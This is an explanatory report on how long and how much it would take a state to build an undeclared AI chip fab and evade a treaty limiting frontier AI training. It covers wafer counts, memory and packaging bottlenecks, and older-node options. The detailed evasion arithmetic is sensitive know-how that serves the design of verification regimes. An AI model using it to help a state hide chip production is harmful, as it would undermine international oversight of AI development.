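# How long and how much it would take a state to build a secret AI chip fab

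## What is a secret chip fab, and what does a breakout timeline measure?

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon. The most important chips for artificial intelligence (AI) perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training one of the largest AI systems takes many thousands of these chips running together, often for months. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit such training. None is in force, and most depend on governments knowing where the chips are. A state that could make AI chips secretly could evade the limits. A secret fab is one that a state has not declared under an agreement that requires it to. A breakout timeline estimates how long that state would need, after deciding to cheat, to produce a useful quantity of chips.

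### Why agreements would count chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting frontier AI development. Under its terms, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and monitor runs above 10^22. To enforce this, states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and allow no group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

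If each H100 ran at 40% of its rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^24 operations would take about five years on 16 chips and about six days on 5,000.

Governments could instead search for the data centres that house the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this less reliable. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they judge that a state could probably hide one. Twenty such sites, linked by a network, might train one large model together. Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI, so inspectors would spend much of their time at irrelevant sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs are necessary for AI chip production, and inspectors there could count the chips before they leave.

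That argument holds only if every fab is known. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the verification methods they describe require secret AI chip production to be infeasible, and they leave how to ensure this to other work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes fab inspections as one check. It also lists local chip manufacture as a way to evade another check, the monitoring of customs data.

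The terms "declared" and "undeclared" come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, calls a facility undeclared if a state was required to report it and did not, even if the facility is still under construction. Under a similar rule for chips, a state would be in violation years before its secret fab processed a wafer. The IAEA also looks for undeclared production inside declared facilities. Similarly, a state could make undeclared chips without a secret fab by processing unreported wafers in a declared one.

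### From blank wafer to server

A fab makes many chips at once on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive material called resist. A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. The fab repeats this sequence for dozens of layers, first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and its cycle time, the time from starting a wafer to finishing it, runs to months. A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it starts each month, called wafer starts per month.

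Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print their finest patterns with 193-nanometre light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print finer patterns in fewer steps. A fab without EUV can still make small features by splitting a layer's pattern across several exposures, but this adds steps and chances for error.

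Manufacturers name each generation of chip technology, or node, in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 14 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm. These names once matched a measured dimension but are now only labels. Mature nodes are those at 28 nm and older. The H100 belongs to the 5 nm generation.

Each finished wafer carries a grid of dies, the individual chips before packaging. Test equipment probes every die because some will not work. The share that works is called the yield. Yield depends on the defect density, which is the average number of defects per square centimetre serious enough to stop a chip from working. It also depends on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain such a defect. AI processors are among the largest dies made.

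A working die needs memory and packaging before it is a usable AI chip. The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, which come from a different kind of fab. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory closely enough that they work as one unit. Technicians then test the package, mount it on a board, build several boards into a server (commonly with eight processors), and connect the servers into a cluster with fast network links. A state with a secret processor fab would therefore also need a source of HBM and advanced packaging to make usable AI chips.

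### Significant quantities and the one-year target

Nuclear inspectors faced a question about timing decades before anyone asked it about chips. Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty aim for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and an early paper in the IAEA's Bulletin describes how the agency put numbers on both phrases. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

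The IAEA tied the timeliness of detection to conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material it holds into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's current glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Advisers to the agency recommended that detection take no longer than conversion, to within an order of magnitude. The conversion estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs and tested its processes. A chip timeline based on the same assumption would begin with a working fab and leave out most of the work.

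A state can seek a nuclear bomb through a breakout or a sneakout. In a breakout, it openly leaves or breaks an agreement and races to the forbidden capability before others can respond. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) describes the aim as a fait accompli. In a sneakout, the state uses undeclared facilities while seeming to comply. *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (Reuters, 2014) gives the example of a uranium enrichment plant built without the inspectors' knowledge.

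The best-known breakout timeline comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defined it as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. It estimated the timeline at 2 to 3 months before the deal and at least one year under it, for at least ten years. The negotiators lengthened the timeline by reducing the equipment and material Iran would start with. Installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would fall from about 19,000 to 6,104, and the stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

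One year has no technical meaning of its own. The April version of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes Jon Wolfsthal, an official on President Obama's National Security Council, who wrote that the goal was to leave enough time "to generate an international response". He is describing a response window, the time between detecting a violation and the moment when responding would be too late. A breakout time therefore means little unless it is compared with how quickly others can detect a violation and respond. Samore (2015) makes the same point in *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, calling breakout time a technical benchmark whose practical value depends on when others would notice and what they would do.

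The figure also left out sneakout, because it assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The US government had judged covert plants more likely, as the Congressional Research Service noted in its October 2026 update. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, had objected to the emphasis on declared plants before the deal was signed. The IAEA had by then found six countries in violation of their commitments (Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria). All six had hidden activities they were obliged to report, and none had tried to divert declared material that inspectors were monitoring. Six cases are a small sample, and North Korea did leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly in 2003, but Acton argues persuasively that inspectors watched declared sites so well that cheating there made little sense.

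According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the earlier nuclear safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though all the weapon programmes behind them were discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failures, but Baker cautions that it has faced only a few known attempts at serious violations.

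### Where chips differ from uranium

Even the nuclear threshold is partly a convention. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium and the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, which the agency can hardly afford. But the threshold also has a physical basis, because too little plutonium can't produce a nuclear explosion. Computing power has no such minimum. More of it allows a more capable system, the same system sooner, or more copies running at once. Scher and Thiergart ask whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents and conclude that nobody can answer this with the information now available.

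Any number negotiators chose would soon be out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. This matters a great deal for a project as slow as a fab. Suppose the fab took five years, the threefold rate held throughout, and the cheating state had access to every improvement. A task that needed 100,000 H100s when the state decided to build would need about 400 when the fab was ready.

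Whether that helps the state depends on what makes AI dangerous. If the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability, the state needs less computing power each year to get there, and a small, late fab may be enough. If it comes from being ahead of everyone else, the small fab stays behind, because rivals with more chips benefit from the same algorithms. An agreement could change both cases. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs, so the computing power needed would fall more slowly, but the state could more easily overtake legal AI projects if they had stopped advancing.

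Chips also wear out, whereas a significant quantity of uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 700 million years, barely decays. Processors under heavy load fail over a period of years, and those that survive use more electricity than newer designs for the same work. A state with a low-output secret fab would lose some of its chips while it was still building up its stock. But the legal stock would age too, so if an agreement had stopped new production, a modest secret supply would matter more each year.

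Analysts could calculate Iran's timeline from centrifuges inspectors had counted and uranium they had weighed. A secret fab starts without machines or a working process, so its timeline depends mostly on construction and learning, which are harder to predict. Learning is also hard to reverse. By 2022, US officials put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. They said returning to the deal's limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges.

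### Seven stages and three routes

A chip timeline is a sum of stages, some of which overlap.

| Stage | What happens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining tools | The state buys, diverts, copies or develops the machines | Runs alongside building |
| Building | Crews erect the cleanroom and its power, water and gas supplies | Runs alongside obtaining tools |
| Installing and qualifying tools | Engineers connect each machine and prove that it performs to specification | Can begin in finished parts of the building |
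| Raising yield | Engineers run wafers, trace defects and adjust the process | Produces some working dies along the way |
| Wafer cycle time | Production wafers pass through every step | Also limits how fast engineers learn from each trial |
| Packaging | Technicians join processor dies to HBM and test the result | Proceeds while later wafers are in the fab |
| Assembling a cluster | Technicians build and connect servers as chips accumulate | The data centre can be ready in advance |

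A breakout timeline can be much shorter when stages of the work overlap. When the Iran deal was concluded, US intelligence judged that Iran would need a year to produce the fissile material and a year for the remaining work on a weapon. Because Iran could do both at once, the total was about one year.

The same arithmetic applies to a fab. In an invented example, obtaining tools and building the fab take 24 months each, qualification and raising yield take 12 each, the wafer cycle takes 3, packaging takes 2 and the cluster takes 3. Done one after another, these steps take 80 months. With tools and building in parallel, the total is 56. If obtaining the tools took 60 months instead, the total would be 92, and faster construction would not shorten it.

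A breakout timeline also needs a stated end point. A first working chip may come long before a cluster large enough to matter, because a small fab needs time to make enough chips. Wasil and colleagues call detection "early" if it comes before the state has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage, which suggests measuring the time to the cluster.

A state can take three routes through these stages. It can build a new fab with machines that its own industry develops, equip a new fab with tools copied from known machines or diverted from legal uses, or withdraw from the agreement and make forbidden chips in its declared fabs. The first two routes are forms of sneakout, which the state must conceal through most of the seven stages, and the third is breakout. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) made a similar distinction for nuclear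 material and set overt breakout aside, on the grounds that open diversion gives timely warning by itself. The warning would be just as clear for chips, but other states would have less time to act on it, because a state that already runs suitable fabs has the building, tools and engineers in place.

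## How many wafers does a frontier AI training cluster need?

A breakout timeline ends when the state has a cluster large enough to train frontier AI, so it depends on how many wafers that cluster takes. A convenient unit is a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the largest in the world in September 2024. Its processors take surprisingly few wafers, and its memory takes several times as many.

### Processors

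Engineers commonly estimate the number of whole dies on a round wafer with this formula:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, one for each die diagonal that fits along the wafer's circumference. The diagonal of a square die is √(2S). The H100's processor die measures about 814 square millimetres. On a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies.

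If 60% of the processors on a wafer work, each wafer yields about 38 usable ones, so 100,000 processors take about 2,600 wafers. A fab starting 2,000 wafers a month would make about 0.9 million usable processors a year. These figures, like all those below that assume a 60% yield, are illustrative and do not describe any real fab.

The inputs are fairly close to industry figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses a similar calculation to estimate the big chip designers' wafer use. It leaves out a 3 mm band at the wafer's edge, which cuts the 63 dies to 60. It puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with large dies towards the bottom of the range. It also allows for working processors lost when packaging fails, which is 1–5% of them for the H100's type of packaging. With these corrections and the same 60% yield, 100,000 chips take about 2,900 wafers.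 Across Epoch AI's range of yields, they take between 2,000 and 3,500.

By the chip industry's standards, 2,600 wafers is very few. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs finished about 1.1 million wafers at the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes in the last quarter of 2025, which works out to 2,600 in less than six hours.

### Memory

An H100 carries 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM in five stacks of 16 GB. Each stack contains eight memory dies, so one processor needs 40. According to Epoch AI, a stack's standard footprint is 11 by 11 millimetres. If a memory die fills that footprint, the formula puts 523 on a wafer. At a 60% yield, 100,000 H100s need about 12,700 memory wafers, nearly five times as many as the processors need. Even if every memory die worked, the H100s would need 7,600 memory wafers, because the 40 memory dies in each one cover about 4,800 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 814 for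 the processor. Each stack also sits on a base die that connects it to the processor, and these would add roughly 1,600 wafers.

To keep up with a processor line of 2,000 wafer starts per month, a state would need a memory line of about 9,600, which few countries could manage even openly. Epoch AI's study of Huawei uses industry estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafer starts per month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. Analysts expected that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026.

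Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make more processor dies than Huawei could find memory for. They estimated that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung before US export controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Once the foreign stacks ran out, they expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026.

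Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, several times that forecast. But only about 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on the old stockpile or on smuggling. So the forecast was nearly right about the limit set by Chinese HBM, though far too low on total output. The Ascend 950PR, which uses the slower memory, has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for training and running the leading language models.

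A state that hid only a processor line would still need memory, but this would be a strong barrier only if the agreement required inspectors to track HBM stacks as carefully as processors and states to declare their stockpiles at the start. For example, a stockpile of 13 million stacks would supply a 2,000-wafer line making 910Cs at a 60% yield for almost three years. Memory diverted from legal production might also be hard to notice. At $12 to $15 per GB, the HBM for 0.9 million H100s would cost about $1 billion, or 3% of the $35 billion the world spent on HBM in 2025.

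### Newer Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascends

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures H100-equivalents by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI companies now use widely. The H100 is rated at nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in this format, twice its 16-bit speed.

Most of Nvidia's 2026 output belongs to two newer generations, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. The B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks that hold 288 GB in total. Each processor die is close to 850 square millimetres, about the largest that manufacturers can make. The B300's rated 8-bit speed is about 2.3 times the H100's. Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and Epoch AI's production totals imply that it equals about 0.8 of an H100. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres and equals about half an H100. For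 all four chips, the table assumes a 60% yield for every die and memory dies of 11 by 11 mm.

| | H100 | B300 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT (96 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies per chip | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 63 | 60 | 80 | 143 |
| Memory dies per chip | 40 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Processor wafers for 100,000 chips | 2,600 | 5,600 | 4,200 | 2,300 |
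| Processor wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2,600 | 2,400 | 5,200 | 4,700 |
| Memory wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents | 12,700 | 13,300 | 25,500 | 20,400 |

The H100 and B300 are both made on processes from the same 5 nm family. A B300 uses twice as much processor silicon as an H100 and has slightly more than twice the computing power, so the two need about the same number of wafers per unit of computing power. Huawei's chips are made on less advanced processes and need about twice as many wafers for the same computing power. Comparing equal numbers of chips would hide this, since 100,000 Ascend 950s take fewer processor wafers than 100,000 H100s.

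Yield can matter more than any of these differences. Halving it doubles the number of wafers needed. Assuming a 60% yield for every chip also favours large dies, which are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield 12% on a die of 800 square millimetres with the same density of defects. By the same relation, the 950's dies would yield about 35% and the 910C's about 18%. At 60%, the state would need nearly the same number of wafers with either chip, but at these yields it would need about 7,900 wafers of 950s or 17,600 wafers of 910Cs for 100,000 H100-equivalents.

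Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC's less mature process. A new secret fab would have at least as much reason to keep its dies small.

Huawei got those TSMC dies despite export controls, partly through a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that it got more than 2.9 million. A line starting 2,000 wafers a month would need about 30 months to make that many at a 60% yield. Undeclared stocks of processor dies could therefore matter as much as a secret fab.

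### The largest clusters and the world's supply

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre had a capacity of about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. In mid-2026 the largest known site was the data centre Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates had a capacity of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If the trend held, the largest site would reach about 1.3 million in December 2026. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of a training cluster, because a company may use part of a site to serve customers or spread one training run over several sites.

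The worldwide total is less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a figure of 20.2 million AI chips, citing Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, but the number is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. It matches a separate Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It also includes only 1.12 million for China, which is less than the 1.3 million Ascends that Patel and colleagues' figures give for Huawei alone in 2024 and 2025.

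The total has grown a lot since then. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 figures for more than 60 very large data centres, which together represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which may be somewhat high for July because some of the sites were still under construction. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would have reached 34 million by the end of July and 46 million by the start of December. Both sources are consistent with a total of 40 to 50 million in late 2026.

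Even this figure is a count of deliveries by the five largest AI chip designers. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out, and delivered chips can wait weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

The next table converts these quantities into wafers and production time. It treats all the computing power as H100s and assumes a 60% yield and a line that already runs steadily at 2,000 processor wafer starts per month. The first row shows the cluster that could reach the draft treaty's limit on training runs in about six days.

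| Target | H100-equivalents | Processor wafers | Memory wafers | Processor output time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-limit run in six days | 5,000 | 130 | 640 | 2 days |
| Largest cluster, September 2024 | 100,000 | 2,600 | 12,700 | 1.3 months |
| Largest known site, mid-2026 | 700,000 | 18,500 | 89,000 | 9 months |
| Trend for the largest site, December 2026 | 1.3 million | 34,000 | 166,000 | 17 months |
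| World total, end of 2025 | 20.2 million | 530,000 | 2.6 million | 22 years |
| World total implied for July 2026 | 44 million | 1.2 million | 5.6 million | 49 years |

A line of this size could break the treaty's limit almost at once, but it could not come close to the world's total supply. It also would not catch up with the largest site if legal clusters kept growing. The largest site has 1.3 million H100-equivalents. With a doubling time of seven months, that figure rises by about 130,000 a month, while the line adds about 76,000. If an agreement stopped legal clusters from growing, the cheating state could match the largest site in a year and a half.

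A year of the line's output, 0.9 million, would also roughly double the number of chips worldwide that could remain untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner, and they expect that further work could trace all but about a million.

### Why the wafer count is misleading

Processor wafers are the easiest input for the AI industry to get. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value and 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced processor wafers. For this reason, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from memory shipments to project how many AI chips the world could make.

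Packaging also uses wafers. The processor and its memory sit side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. An H100's interposer must cover at least 1,400 square millimetres to hold the processor and five stacks of memory. By the same formula, about 32 interposers of that size fit on a wafer, so 100,000 chips need at least 3,100 interposer wafers, which is more than the processors need. Interposers are much simpler to make than processors, but the state still needs a plant that can make them and attach the dies with few losses, because each failed attachment wastes a working processor and all of its memory.

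The output times in the table also leave out the wait before the first finished chip. Epoch AI allows about ten weeks between a finished processor wafer and a finished chip, and five months between starting a Chinese memory wafer and shipping the Ascend that uses it. A state making its own memory would therefore wait more than six months for its first 100,000 chips, even if every plant were already working, and would then have to build the servers.

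An H100-equivalent may also do less useful work than an H100, because the measure compares rated speeds and ignores memory, networking and software. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A state that designed its own chip would have to write and debug much of the software for it without outside customers to find the faults.

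The wafer count is a misleading guide to the effort of building a secret fab, because a smaller cluster needs fewer wafers but most of the same work. At TSMC's price of about $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, the 2,600 wafers behind 100,000 H100s cost about $46 million. TSMC can charge so little because it spreads the cost of its fabs over hundreds of thousands of wafers a quarter. A secret fab would need a complete set of machines and a working process before it finished its first good wafer, whether it went on to make 130 or 18,500.

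This helps explain why people looking at the same quantities reach opposite conclusions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, wrote that if advanced AI needed only about 100,000 wafers, manufacturing them would be easy, but they had in mind an industry that already runs the fabs. The largest site of mid-2026 needs roughly that many wafers, counting memory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret production of frontier chips infeasible today because of the complexity and size of the fabs, but they offer no figures. The wafer estimates don't support the argument from size, because a small fab could supply a dangerous cluster. The case for infeasibility therefore has to rest on how hard it is to get even a small fab working.

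## Could older chip technology supply enough useful compute?

A state could make its secret fab easier to build by choosing an older node. Many companies run fabs at 28 nm or older, and those fabs need no EUV machines. But to get the same computing power, the state would need more wafers and electricity, and would have to connect far more chips.

### Four nodes compared

The table compares Nvidia data-centre chips from four generations, plus one hypothetical design. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, except for the M40, which is listed at its 32-bit speed because it had no faster 16-bit mode. Energy per operation is the chip's rated power divided by its peak speed, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The wafers and megawatts are what 100,000 H100-equivalents would need at a 60% yield, counting only processors.

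| Node | Chip | Trillion operations a second per die | Picojoules per operation | Wafers | Megawatts | EUV needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Nvidia M40 (2015) | 7 | 36 | 260,000 | 3,500 | No |
| 28 nm | Hypothetical modern design | 60 | 4.2 | 43,000 | 410 | No |
| 14 nm class | Nvidia V100 (2017) | 125 | 2.4 | 21,000 | 240 | No |
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 1.3 | 8,500 | 130 | No |
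| 5 nm | Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 0.7 | 2,600 | 70 | Usually |

28 nm chips can perform better than the M40. Nvidia designed the M40 before it began building circuits specifically for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, and much of the later improvement came from such circuits and from less precise arithmetic. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, also a 28 nm chip from 2015, had these circuits. It performed 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers at a rated 75 watts, or about 0.8 picojoules per operation, a little over twice what the H100 uses in its own 8-bit format. But it could only run models, not train them, and its memory supplied data at about a hundredth of the H100's rate.

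The hypothetical chip illustrates what a state might design at 28 nm today. Scaling newer chips down to the M40's transistor density and clock rate gives 47 trillion operations a second for the V100 and 81 trillion for the H100. The table assumes 60 trillion, from an 800-square-millimetre die that draws 250 watts, the same power as the M40.

Measurements of individual circuits suggest that the assumed energy use is, if anything, too high. *Exstill* (2026) collects figures showing that the energy needed for an arithmetic operation fell by a factor of only 2.1 to 4.3 between 45 nm and 7 nm. The energy needed to send a signal along a wire fell by less than half, and the energy needed to reach external memory through a conventional interface did not change. The hypothetical chip is assumed to use 3.3 times as much energy per operation as the A100, even though the step from 28 nm to 7 nm is smaller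 than the step from 45 nm to 7 nm.

The use of EUV distinguishes the last row from the others, but the boundary isn't sharp. SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, uses only DUV and fits 113 million transistors in a square millimetre. Epoch AI places it between the 5 nm and 7 nm classes. N+3 is half as dense as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than N+3.

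### The cost argument of 2020

The usual case against old chips comes from *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *AI Chips* estimates what the same AI chip would cost to make and run at each node. Khan and Mann used TSMC's investment in its fabs to fit a trend in the cost of capacity over time, then gave each node the capital cost for the year it entered production. They added other costs and profit in the proportions found in TSMC's accounts.

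TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reports estimates that a wafer cost $3,984 at the 16/12 nm node, $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm. The analysts estimated that a chip with the same number of transistors cost $331 at 16/12 nm and $238 at 5 nm. The older chip cost more because it took up more of the wafer. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives about 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5 nm.

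Electricity widened the difference because larger transistors use more energy, and in a data centre that runs day and night the power bill soon exceeds the price of the chips. Khan and Mann concluded that using older AI chips would cost at least ten times as much overall. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020), a shorter brief based on the same work, counts the cost over three years, the typical life of a chip.

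Jones (2020), whose company sells cost models to the chip industry, argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that Khan and Mann had made two errors in estimating prices. They assumed that a fab loses 25% of its value a year, but TSMC writes off its equipment over five years and its buildings over ten, so even a new fab loses less than 20%. They also applied the same profit margin to every node, although margins are higher on old ones. Jones concluded that their prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by a factor of ten. Correcting these errors would strengthen Khan and Mann's conclusion, because it makes new chips cheaper relative to old ones.

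The argument only partly applies to a secret fab. Khan counted every node at 16 nm or below as state of the art, so the tenfold penalty applies to 28 nm and older, not to 14 nm or 7 nm. Electricity has also become a minor cost for a company buying chips at market prices. An H100 costs about $31,000, far more than its silicon, because the price includes memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit. Its share of a data centre's power, about 1.2 kilowatts, costs roughly $840 a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A state making its own chips at 28 nm would be closer to the situation in the 2020 report, where electricity was a larger share of the cost.

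*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, challenges the importance of the node itself. It divides an AI program's running time into a share r<sub>c</sub> limited by arithmetic, a share r<sub>bw</sub> limited by memory bandwidth and a share r<sub>l</sub> limited by delays. If a new node speeds these up by factors of s<sub>c</sub>, s<sub>bw</sub> and s<sub>l</sub>, the whole program speeds up by:

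speedup = 1 / (r<sub>bw</sub>/s<sub>bw</sub> + r<sub>c</sub>/s<sub>c</sub> + r<sub>l</sub>/s<sub>l</sub>)

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic about 14.5 times faster but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, since a 12 nm chip can use the same HBM. A program that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic therefore runs at most 2.9 times faster.

That result depends heavily on the 64%. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory the rest, the same formula would give a speedup of about 6. Training is typically limited by arithmetic, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) notes, so the larger figure is probably closer for a state that wants to train models. (IFP is the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.)

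The article also describes Galileo, a 12 nm chip that exists only in simulation and would roughly match an H100. Its larger version would perform 590 trillion operations a second on an 830-square-millimetre die, nearly five times as many as Nvidia's V100, a real 12 nm chip of similar size. Even in simulation, it trained the one language model in the comparison more slowly than the H100 did. A better design could make up for some of the performance lost by using an older node, but simulation alone isn't enough evidence for a fivefold gain.

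### Can a state that ignores cost use 28 nm?

Governments have paid for weapons programmes that no company would consider profitable. A state would need about 1.65 million of the hypothetical 28 nm chips, made from 43,000 wafers, to match 100,000 H100s. The state would need 32,000 wafers if the chip performed as well as the scaled-down H100, and 55,000 if it performed only as well as the scaled-down V100.

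At an assumed $3,000 a wafer, 43,000 wafers would cost about $130 million. If servers and cooling added the same proportion of power as they do for H100s, the cluster would draw about 700 megawatts, compared with 120 for the H100s. Its electricity would cost about $500 million a year, nearly four times the price of the wafers. Running costs would far exceed the cost of the chips, as Khan and Mann found, but a determined government could pay them.

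Other difficulties would remain:

- **Time.** A fab starting 2,000 wafers a month would need about 21 months to start them all, compared with six weeks at 5 nm. A large declared fab starting 50,000 a month could do it in under a month.
- **Power.** Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide a 6-megawatt data centre. This cluster would need as much power as more than 100 of them.
- **Memory.** With just one HBM stack for each processor, the state would need 1.65 million stacks, more than three times as many as 100,000 H100s use.
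- **Faults.** When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 1.65 million chips would stop about every two minutes.

No one has trained a model on anything like that many chips. xAI's Colossus, one of the largest clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), had 200,000. A state indifferent to cost can ignore the economic argument against 28 nm chips, but it would still face an engineering problem that money alone may not solve and a power demand that would be hard to hide.

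A state could avoid much of this by training more slowly. About 1,300 of the hypothetical chips, running for a year at 40% of their rated speed, would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. They would come from 35 wafers and draw just over half a megawatt. A year-long run of 10^26 operations would take 130,000 chips from 3,400 wafers, and about 56 megawatts. For comparison, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months. A ban on secret fabs at 7 nm and below would therefore not be enough to enforce the treaty's limit.

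### Which military uses need newer chips?

Military AI covers tasks whose computing needs differ by a factor of many millions. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (2023) groups AI chips by power consumption and purpose, from chips for tiny sensors to those for cameras, small drones, driverless vehicles and data centres.

Guidance and drones belong near the bottom of that range. The chip has to recognise objects and steer on a few watts, and a 28 nm chip can do that. The Phantom 4, a consumer drone DJI released in 2016, used a 28 nm vision chip, the Myriad 2, to help it avoid obstacles. Tesla's 2019 driver-assistance computer used a 14 nm chip. A newer node would let a drone run a larger model on the same battery, but a state could make chips for a great many drones from a few hundred 28 nm wafers.

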